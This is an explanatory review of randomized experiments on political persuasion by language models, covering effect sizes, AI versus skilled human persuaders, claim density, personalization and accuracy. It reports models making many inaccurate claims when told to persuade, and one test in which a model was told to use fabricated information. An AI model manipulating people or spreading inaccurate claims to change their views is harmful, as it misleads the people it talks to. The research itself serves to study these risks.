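# Personalized persuasion by language models: what the experiments show about rare, large effects

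## How persuasion is measured, and what an average can hide

Personalized persuasion by language models uses AI systems that produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, to change people's opinions or choices one person at a time. A model can write a message for a particular reader, or hold a conversation and answer each objection as it comes up. Canvassers and salespeople have long worked this way, but a model can hold many conversations at once. Since 2023, researchers have run randomized experiments to find out how well this kind of persuasion works, mostly on political opinions.

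Experiments on persuasion by language models usually report how many points, on average, talking to the model moved people toward its position, compared with people who did not talk to it. Much of the worry about the technology is about tail effects, which are rare and very large. They add little to the average but may matter more than all the other effects combined.

### The standard experiment

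The studies use nearly the same procedure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) followed it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each one a political issue. Participants rated three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in a few sentences. The researchers then randomly assigned most participants to talk with a language model instructed to argue for a fixed position, some to read a static message (a fixed text of about 200 words), and the rest to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations ran from 2 to 10 turns. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards,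 everyone rated the same three statements again.

The control group is there because people change their answers anyway. Someone who rates a statement twice in a quarter of an hour may give 60 and then 66 for no reason at all, or may think harder the second time. That drift happens in both groups. Since only chance separates the groups, the gap between their final ratings estimates what the conversation did. In symbols, let $Y_i(1)$ be the final rating that person $i$ would give after the conversation and $Y_i(0)$ the rating the same person would give without it. The average effect is

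$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr]$$

and the experiment estimates it by subtracting the control group's mean from the mean of the people who had the conversation. Nobody ever sees both ratings for one person, so the individual terms inside the sum stay unknown. This is the source of most of the trouble with tails.

The first rating is still useful because adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise, and because it shows who disagreed to begin with. Knowing who disagreed helps in interpreting an average effect, since a person who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 points among those who were initially opposed.

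Researchers differ in what they give the control group. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed the control group a video unrelated to politics. Others use a control conversation, a similar chat on an unrelated topic, so that the novelty of talking to a machine cannot explain the result.

Even a well-run study can overstate persuasion in two ways. If people who dislike being argued with leave halfway, those who stay will look more persuadable than the public is. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants after assignment, and their main results held when they assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds. Some participants also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This is harder to fix, because a control group that watched an unrelated video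 has no similar clue about what to answer.

### Points, odds and people who switch

A "3-point effect" can mean that the average answer moved 3 points on a 0–100 agreement scale or, when the outcome is yes or no, that three more people in every hundred said yes. No fixed formula converts one into the other, because the number of people who change sides depends partly on where they started. Suppose everyone in a group moves 3 points toward agreement. If half of them started at 48, that half crosses the midpoint, but if nobody started between 47 and 50, nobody crosses it.

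Other papers report odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A change in odds means little without the starting level. If the odds of agreeing rise by half, a group that started at 50 percent agreement reaches 60 percent, but one that started at 5 percent reaches only a little over 7 percent.

How researchers code the answers can matter as much as the scale. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale and then, as preregistered, recoded any support for a policy as 1 and indifference or opposition as 0. A one-point move from "neither" to mild agreement therefore counted as a full change from 0 to 1, while a move of the same size from strong to mild opposition counted as no change.

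*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders but measured persuasion in different ways. The outcomes included support for a policy, intentions to act, compliance in a quiz where the persuader pushed a particular answer, and readers' own ratings of how effective a message was, which may overstate real persuasion. Some studies used five-point scales, some 101-point scales, and some a yes-or-no choice. To combine the results, the meta-analysis took the usual approach of dividing each difference in means by the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their spread), with a small correction for sample size. The result, Hedges' *g*, has no units, but standardizing does not make a change in opinion equivalent to a change in behavior. Hedges' *g* also depends on how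 much the answers vary. A 3-point shift comes out as 0.1 where the standard deviation is 30 points and as 0.2 where it is 15, so the same shift looks twice as large in a more like-minded sample.

### The benchmark: political advertising

Whether an effect of a few points is large depends on how well campaigns could persuade voters before chatbots. In the United States, the obvious comparison is video advertising, since television alone takes almost half the budget of a typical congressional campaign. Campaigns test their ads but seldom publish disappointing results, so the most useful evidence comes from a complete archive of tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every candidate-persuasion test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on one commercial platform, Swayable, a total of 146 experiments,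 617 ads and some 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either an ad or a public service announcement on a topic like texting while driving, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers rescaled the answers to 0–100.

| Elections | Average effect of one ad on vote choice (points) | 95% interval | Standard deviation between ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.6 to 2.9 | 1.4 |
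| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 |

Converting the answers to a yes-or-no vote gave similar results, so here, unusually, the effect in points on the scale is about the same as the effect in voters per hundred. Even these figures probably overstate the ads' effects, because respondents watched the whole video as part of a survey and answered immediately afterward. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field.

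In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report 59 experiments that tested 49 ads on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad moved a candidate's favorability by 0.05 on a five-point scale. The scale spans four points from end to end, so this equals a little over 1 point on a 100-point scale, close to the effect of the 2020 ads in the Swayable archive. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

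These numbers are hard to compare directly with a chatbot's 9 or 10 points. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a conventional video of 30 to 60 seconds, with no AI involved, raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. That is more than ten times the effect of a presidential ad in the archive, but the gap is more likely to come from differences between the studies than from an exceptional video. Chen and colleagues asked about a policy on which many people have no settled view, while the archive concerns candidates whom voters know and mostly already like or dislike. Their yes-or-no coding also counts a small shift from one side to the other as a full change of position. We don't know how much each difference contributes. The video can be compared more fairly with the chatbots in the same experiment, which raised support by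 20.3 points on the same question among participants from the same pool. The advertising benchmark therefore gives a sense of scale, around 1 or 2 points for a candidate and possibly far more for a policy, but dividing one study's effect by another's gives a number with little meaning.

### One average, many distributions

Take an average effect of 3 points on a 0–100 scale, in a group of 100 people. The group has moved 300 points in total, and there are many ways to share those out:

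- All 100 people move 3 points.
- Ten people move 30 points and 90 do not move.
- Three people move the full 100, from complete rejection to complete agreement, and 97 do not move.
- Fifty people move 10 points toward the message and fifty recoil from it by 4.

The average effect is the same in all four cases, but the consequences differ. If everyone shifts by 3 points, most of them would struggle to notice, and the shift may disappear within days. Three complete conversions are more serious, especially if the opinion is about whether to stop taking a medicine or whether violence is justified.

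Large effects are even harder to detect when they are rarer. If one person in a thousand moves 80 points and nobody else moves, the average rises by 0.08 points. The presidential tests in the Swayable archive had about 300,000 respondents, and the uncertainty around their average was still more than 0.08 points.

A small average effect could hide large effects in a particular subgroup or in a few scattered individuals. Coppock and colleagues looked for subgroups that responded strongly to advertising, and found that Democrats, Republicans and independents were all moved by similarly small amounts, whether or not they lived in battleground states. This is decent evidence against a large persuadable bloc defined by party. It is much weaker evidence against large effects in scattered individuals, because a subgroup effect is itself an average, and three people in a hundred could be converted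 in every group without being noticed.

Success could also be uneven between campaigns, with most achieving little and one achieving a great deal. Among the ads in the archive, the standard deviation was about half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, an ad two standard deviations above the mean would have about twice the average effect, moving vote choice by about 5 points in the 2018 races and about 1.5 in the 2020 presidential race. Campaigns would want such ads, but their effects are not vastly larger than average. Even modest differences can matter when an ad reaches many voters. In a simulation of a US Senate race by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign with 5 million dollars gained about 15,000 extra votes by testing its ads and airing the one that did best. Testing was necessary because features such as tone, messenger or the use of facts predicted the winners poorly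 and inconsistently from one election to the next. Whether effects vary more between chatbots, instructions and training methods than between ads has to be measured separately.

Finally, persuasion can have a large outcome even if nobody changes much and no campaign is exceptional, because a small shift in votes can decide an election. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from the opponent and adds one to the other candidate. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network notes that persuasion can therefore net two votes where turning out a new supporter nets one, provided the change lasts until election day. If 10 million people vote and the margin is 50,000, just over 25,000 switchers would reverse the result. That is a quarter of one percent of the voters, under a third of the average effect of a single presidential ad in the Swayable tests. Coppock and colleagues make the same point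 about the small effects they found, and add that they measured one extra ad in the middle of a campaign that had aired hundreds of thousands, not the effect of the whole campaign. A small effect matters this much only when the race is that close, and the other side is usually trying to persuade voters too.

### From contact to action

The number of people who switch their vote on election day is roughly the product of five quantities: the number of people contacted, the share who engage, the immediate change among those who do, the share of that change that remains later, and the share of people who act on it. A survey experiment covers only the middle of this sequence, so it can't show by itself that there would be 25,000 switchers on election day.

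Some invented figures show how quickly the effect of a chatbot shrinks across a whole campaign. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people, and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, hold a real conversation with its chatbot. If a net 5 in 100 of those change their choice, an excellent result by the standards of advertising, that is 1,000 people. If 40 percent of the change lasts, 400 are left, and if 60 percent of those vote, the campaign gains 240 switched votes, about one for every 4,200 people contacted. Only the 40 percent is based on an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month after conversations with one model, GPT-4o.

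A model's total persuasive effect depends on the share of people who engage with it multiplied by its effect on those who do, so doubling either number has the same result. An earlier paper by Chen, Kalla, Le and three co-authors, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (2025), bases its whole assessment on this, treating exposure as equal in importance to the effect on people once exposed. Hackenburg and colleagues call low engagement perhaps the most important constraint on their own results, since they doubt that many people would sustain a long, fact-heavy political discussion with a machine outside a paid survey.

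The simple product can be too high or too low. People who accept an invitation to talk politics with a chatbot may already agree with it, in which case their immediate change will be smaller than a paid sample's. Or a campaign may reach undecided people and have a larger effect than the paid sample shows. Retention is also an average, and it is ambiguous in the same way as the 3 points. If 40 percent is retained, everyone may have kept two fifths of a small shift, or two people in five may have kept all of theirs while the others returned to their original views.

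## How much a conversation with a model changes opinions, and why

The first experiments on persuasion by language models, in 2023 and 2024, mostly used static messages. Some participants read a short argument by a model, others read one by a person, and the researchers compared how much each group's opinions changed. Earlier work had not settled whether models' messages could change people's minds or were merely admired, so Bai and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes directly in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. They found the models' messages about as persuasive as human ones on subjects such as smoking and gun control.

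Huang and Wang (2023) found a similar result in a broader review from the same period. They pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants on many kinds of AI communicators, including automated newscasts and live chats. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that the review found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes or behavior, but that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. These results suggest that a model could replace a human copywriter but would not persuade readers any better.

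### What a conversation adds to a message

The first evidence on whether a conversation persuades better than a fixed text came from *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). Its two studies, on controversial issues in the United States, found that interacting with a model was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, even though a model can answer the reader's objections.

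Hackenburg and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science* in December 2025, found a clear difference. The static message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on the 0–100 agreement scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. For the larger GPT-4.5 the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 more. The paper puts the advantage of conversation at 41 percent and 52 percent. (The first percentage doesn't follow from the effects printed beside it, since 2.9 is 48 percent of 6.1. The ratio probably comes from a separate estimate.)

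The two results may conflict less than they seem, because a small experiment can easily miss a gap of 3 points. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for the first rating, an experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied far more people. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, among the most advanced systems of the time. The 707 political positions came partly from topics on the polling company YouGov's website and partly from GPT-4o, which generated positions on both the left and the right. The researchers then removed unclear or irrelevant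 positions by hand. With so many positions, the average can't depend on one or two subjects on which people are easy to persuade. The participants were not a representative sample of the British public, but weighting them by age, sex and education left the main results substantively the same.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of replying to someone. A person can read 200 words in about a minute, while the average conversation took nine minutes and included much more text. Part of the advantage could come from length alone. To separate the two, an experiment would have to compare the conversation with a static text as long as all the model's replies combined.

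### Candidates, and models with no instruction to persuade

Most of these positions concern policies, and voters tend to have firmer views on candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied candidate preferences in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,000 people were randomly assigned to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes of conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

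The 3.9-point shift among Trump voters is about a quarter of the 15.2 points by which the chatbots in the *Science* study moved people who initially disagreed about a policy. It is also several times the 0.8 points that an average presidential ad achieved in the Swayable archive, although that average includes people who already supported the candidate. The shift does not mean that 3.9 percent of Trump voters switched.

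In the publisher's press release on the study, Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns. Knowing the AI's aim could have made the measured effect smaller, by putting participants on their guard, or larger, by showing them which answer the researchers hoped for.

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot are talking to one that has not been instructed to persuade them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested this more ordinary case with 4,088 Americans, six models and 65 policy proposals. They asked participants to treat the model as a discussion partner, while a control group chatted with it about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy reported that the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics,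 individual answers before and after the conversation differed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. Even when rescaled to 9.4 points out of 100, this figure is not comparable to the average persuasive effect of an instructed model, because it ignores direction. Shifts in either direction add to it, whereas opposite shifts cancel out in an average effect. Hewitt and his co-authors judge the influence they found to be modest compared with that of models instructed to persuade.

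### Models against skilled people

An effect of 9 points is easier to judge if we know what a good human persuader would achieve in the same chat. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an early comparison between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people who earned a bonus when they succeeded in persuading someone. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned a reward for correct ones. While they worked, a human or Claude tried to steer them toward a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human.

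These percentages include answers that people would have given anyway, especially when the persuader argued for the correct answer. In those cases Claude led 88.6 percent to 85.1 percent. Its lead was larger when it argued for a wrong answer, 45.7 percent to 35.4 percent, but most people still did not choose it.

The human persuaders in the quiz had an incentive but no particular skill. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited skilled persuaders. Participants in Britain rated one of ten policy positions, and the website then randomly matched them with an AI model or a human persuader who was online, without telling them which. The typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

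The researchers recruited four kinds of people: ordinary Prolific workers, top performers from a tournament, elite debaters, and professional canvassers. In the tournament, 1,154 workers competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy positions by vote so that they could argue the ones that suited them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All but the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

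| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their average effect (points, 0–100 scale) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

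Skill clearly helped, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the ordinary workers. But the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged almost 13 points. Even the best of the laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, about 4 below the AI. The method behind that estimate pulls extreme scores toward the group's average. This is sensible when each person has held only a dozen or two conversations, but it could hide a true outlier. When Hackenburg and colleagues removed this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were above the AI by a margin that would pass an ordinary significance test. If everyone were exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16 such cases.

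The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides, first by coaching 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second, partly because the AI was less persuasive the second time. (The table shows a smaller lead over debaters because it comes from an analysis that pools all the experiments.)

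The researchers' second attempt was to slow the AI down and shorten its replies. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In a separate condition, they delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and held them to the debaters' average length. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct for past errors. For example, if debaters averaged 50 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half would be 40.

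The slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI at full speed did 4.2 points better than the slowed version. Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half turns, so the slowed AI's smaller effect did not come from people ending the conversation early.

This result limits how far the comparison applies outside a chat window. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. A spoken conversation would hold both sides to roughly the same pace, which may remove much of the AI's advantage, though voice and rapport could shift the balance either way. The experiment's rules slowed people further by barring them from pasting prepared text or typing before the other person had replied. A real campaign worker might have a file of ready answers. The persuaders were also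 strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better than any of them.

### The number of claims

The most likely explanation for the AI's advantage is the amount of information it gives in a conversation. Researchers measure this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. "The tax raised two billion pounds last year" would count as one, while "the tax is unfair" would not.

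For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every such claim from 668,823 of the models' messages, and it found 466,769. To check the counts, they hired two professional fact-checkers to go through 198 of the messages. The human and automated counts agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

Claim density became the center of the study because of what happened when the researchers varied the models' instructions. Each conversation used one of eight, assigned at random. The basic version only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others described techniques from research on human persuasion:

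- **Storytelling** uses personal experiences and narratives.
- **Moral reframing** connects the position to values the listener already holds.
- **Deep canvassing** draws out the listener's own views at length before making an argument.
- **Information** concentrates on supplying facts and evidence.

The information instruction worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, possibly because people doubt that an AI is sincerely interested in their lives. When humans did the persuading in the 2026 experiments, conversations that relied mainly on stories, values or listening were about as persuasive as those that relied on facts.

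Instructions that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but it is very uncertain because only eight instructions were compared (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.99). A separate analysis of all the randomized conditions gave firmer support. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that claim density accounts for 44 percent of the explainable differences between conditions, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

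The fit was closer in the 2026 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 claims per conversation for the AI at full speed and about 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in average effect. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than the number of words did. After accounting for claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

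This 89 percent applies to group averages, each taken over hundreds of conversations. A variable can predict such averages almost perfectly and still predict very little about how much any one listener's opinion changes.

These figures also don't prove that the claims did the persuading. Researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but not the number of claims. A model told to concentrate on facts may also write longer answers, sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, and any of these might persuade people. Slowing the AI is a more direct intervention, but it changed several things at once. On 0–100 scales, participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and 6 to 7 points lower for how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt. The larger drops are the ones we would expect if the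 claims did the persuading, but people could also lose interest because they had to wait a minute and a half for three sentences.

The number of claims seems to be only part of the answer. The coached debaters' increase of 54 percent came to 1.6 additional claims, which implies that they made between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their facts better or because something other than facts was helping them.

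Liu and colleagues proposed a different explanation for their quiz results. They suggested that Claude may have succeeded because its messages expressed more conviction than the human ones. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2026 and did not find it. Their AI persuaders used fewer words of emphasis than the humans did, but also fewer words of doubt, and adjusting for both did not reduce the AI's lead. Each explanation could be right in its own setting. A quiz taker who doesn't know the answer has little to go on except how sure the other party seems, while an argument about policy leaves more room for evidence.

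Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in at least three ways, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell apart. Each claim might add a small effect. Listeners might treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Or most claims might have no effect, and a longer list is just more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. In that case, a model that predicted the right argument could be as persuasive with far fewer claims.

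### Accuracy

In the *Science* study, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent met that standard. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. But all the messages in that comparison came from a single version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain how reliable the ratings are for the other models.

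Accuracy fell in many of the conditions where persuasion rose. With the information instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent, or about seven per conversation, were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one per conversation, were inaccurate.

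More advanced models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters.

The experiments do not establish why accuracy fell. One plausible reason is that a limited number of well-documented facts support any given position. A model that has to produce 25 claims will run out of those facts and use figures it has weaker grounds for. If so, the errors are a byproduct of making many claims and do not themselves make the model more persuasive.

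Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by instructing one large model to use fabricated information. The model was an estimated 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, too, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. These results suggest that a campaign would gain little by telling its model to lie, and that the model's errors would do little to reduce its persuasiveness, at least within the conversation.

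In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the election study by Lin and colleagues, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that models explicitly told to stay truthful can still spread inaccuracies unevenly, because of imbalances in what the models "know". A model with better information about one side of a dispute will make more errors when it argues for the other, even if nobody intended it.

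Participants showed almost no ability to detect inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People may learn to be more careful with repeated contact. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, participants followed Claude less as the questions went on, while the human persuaders kept their influence. But the quiz had verifiable answers and paid participants for correct ones, and few political conversations have either feature.

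## What knowing about the person adds

If only a few of a model's claims matter to a given listener, a model that could identify those claims could leave out the rest. Political campaigns hoped to tailor messages this way long before chatbots. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data on 50 million Facebook users to target ads in the 2016 US presidential election, and personalized propaganda has been a common fear since. Experiments on language models appear to give conflicting results on whether personalization works. In one, a model with a few facts about its opponent raised the odds of agreement by 81 percent. In another, with more than forty times as many participants, personal information added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

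### Three practices with one name

Take a campaign for a tax on sugary drinks. It could personalize its case in three ways:

- **Choosing a message by group.** The campaign tests several messages in advance, then shows parents the one about children's teeth and pensioners the one about hospital waiting lists. Everyone in a group reads the same text.
- **Profile-based personalization.** The campaign gives a model facts about one person, such as age, party, job or personality, and the model writes for that person.
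- **Tailoring to stated reasons.** The person objects that the tax would hit the poor hardest, and the model answers that objection. It needs no data beyond what the person has just said, and any chatbot can do it.

Sorting people into groups or profiling them only helps if they differ in which message works best on them. Let $\tau_i(m)$ be the effect of message $m$ on person $i$. The most that perfect matching could add to the best single message is

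$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_m \tau_i(m)\;-\;\max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i(m)$$

Suppose a message about teeth moves parents 8 points and pensioners 2, while a message about hospitals moves parents 3 and pensioners 7. With equal numbers of each, either message alone averages 5 points, and sending each group the message that moves it more raises the average to 7.5. But if the message about teeth worked better on both groups, the campaign should send it to everyone, and knowing who is a parent would add nothing. In practice nobody knows $\tau_i(m)$, the effect of message $m$ on person $i$. A campaign has to guess it from traits, and bad guesses can make it less persuasive than if it had sent everyone the message that works best on average.

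Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested group selection in 2023 by trying out messages in advance and using machine learning to choose among them. Selecting by a few demographic traits was 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the single best message, according to the summary by Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*. The advantage appeared on some issues and not on others. It also depended on the advance testing, which told the campaign how each group had responded. A model that writes from a profile usually has no such results and must guess what will appeal to, say, a 54-year-old nurse who votes Republican. (A campaign could also use personal data to pick out the people who are easiest to persuade, but that changes the audience and not the message.)

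### Debates against GPT-4

The best-known evidence for a large gain comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific to debate propositions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, was randomly assigned a side, and debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes, with fixed times for opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions. Participants then rated their agreement again. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

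The comparison group consisted of debates between two people, neither of whom had a profile of the other.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The last row means that GPT-4 with a profile multiplies the odds of a person ending up above any cutoff on the five-point scale by 1.812, compared with debating a human. If 50 in 100 people end up above a cutoff after debating a human, the odds are 1. Raising the odds to 1.812 raises the share to 1.812/2.812, or 64 percent. The ends of the interval give 56 and 72 percent. If only 20 in 100 people end up above the cutoff after debating a human, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.453 and the share rises to 31 percent. An 81 percent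 increase in the odds is therefore 14 more people per hundred in the first case and 11 in the second.

Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human "64.4% of the time". This figure restates the same ratio and leaves out ties, so it does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64 percent of its opponents. In a simpler analysis of average ratings, the advantage over human opponents was 0.36 on the five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100, with an interval from 3 to 15.

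Those 9 points are not comparable with the 9.4-point average effect in the *Science* study, where the control group had no persuasive conversation. Here the comparison group had been arguing with someone. In every condition except GPT-4 with a profile, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because defending a position for ten minutes made them more convinced of it. Part of the 9-point difference therefore comes from the comparison group moving further from its opponents' side, rather than from participants moving toward GPT-4's.

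The 81 percent also combines the effects of two changes, facing GPT-4 instead of a human and facing an opponent with a profile. Isolating the effect of the profile requires comparing GPT-4 with and without one. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 strongly outperformed when it had a profile, but the calculation was wrong. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give the right figure, a 48.7 percent increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (P = 0.07). They now write that the comparison can't conclusively establish any added advantage from personalization, and attribute this to the small number of people in each condition.

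GPT-4 with a profile clearly beat the human debaters and GPT-4 without one did not, but this doesn't by itself show that the profile helped. One result can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two versions of GPT-4 don't differ reliably from each other. A reader could easily have missed this problem even before the correction. Timm and colleagues describe the result as models being about 80 percent more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics, which treats odds as persuasiveness and the human debaters as if they were GPT-4 without a profile.

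Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same six facts. They had only a few minutes to read and use them, so this result may reflect the time limit more than the value of the information.

### Messages matched to ideology and personality

Other studies vary how well a message fits its reader. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used AI-generated messages suited to liberal or conservative readers and, in another study, iPhone ads suited to people high or low in extraversion. These texts addressed a type of reader, so the method is closer to choosing a message by group than to writing for one person.

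In the political study, participants rated messages that fitted their ideology as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. For each standard deviation more liberal they were, participants were willing to donate about $2 more, out of a possible $100, in response to the liberal message than to the conservative one. Messages about fairness and loyalty accounted for most of the effect.

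The result shows that it is better to send liberals a liberal message than a conservative one. But a campaign deciding whether to buy personal data could also send a good message that ignores ideology, and this comparison does not show how well that message would have done. The ratings of persuasiveness are a separate problem, because a liberal may rate a liberal argument as persuasive when she already held the view it supports.

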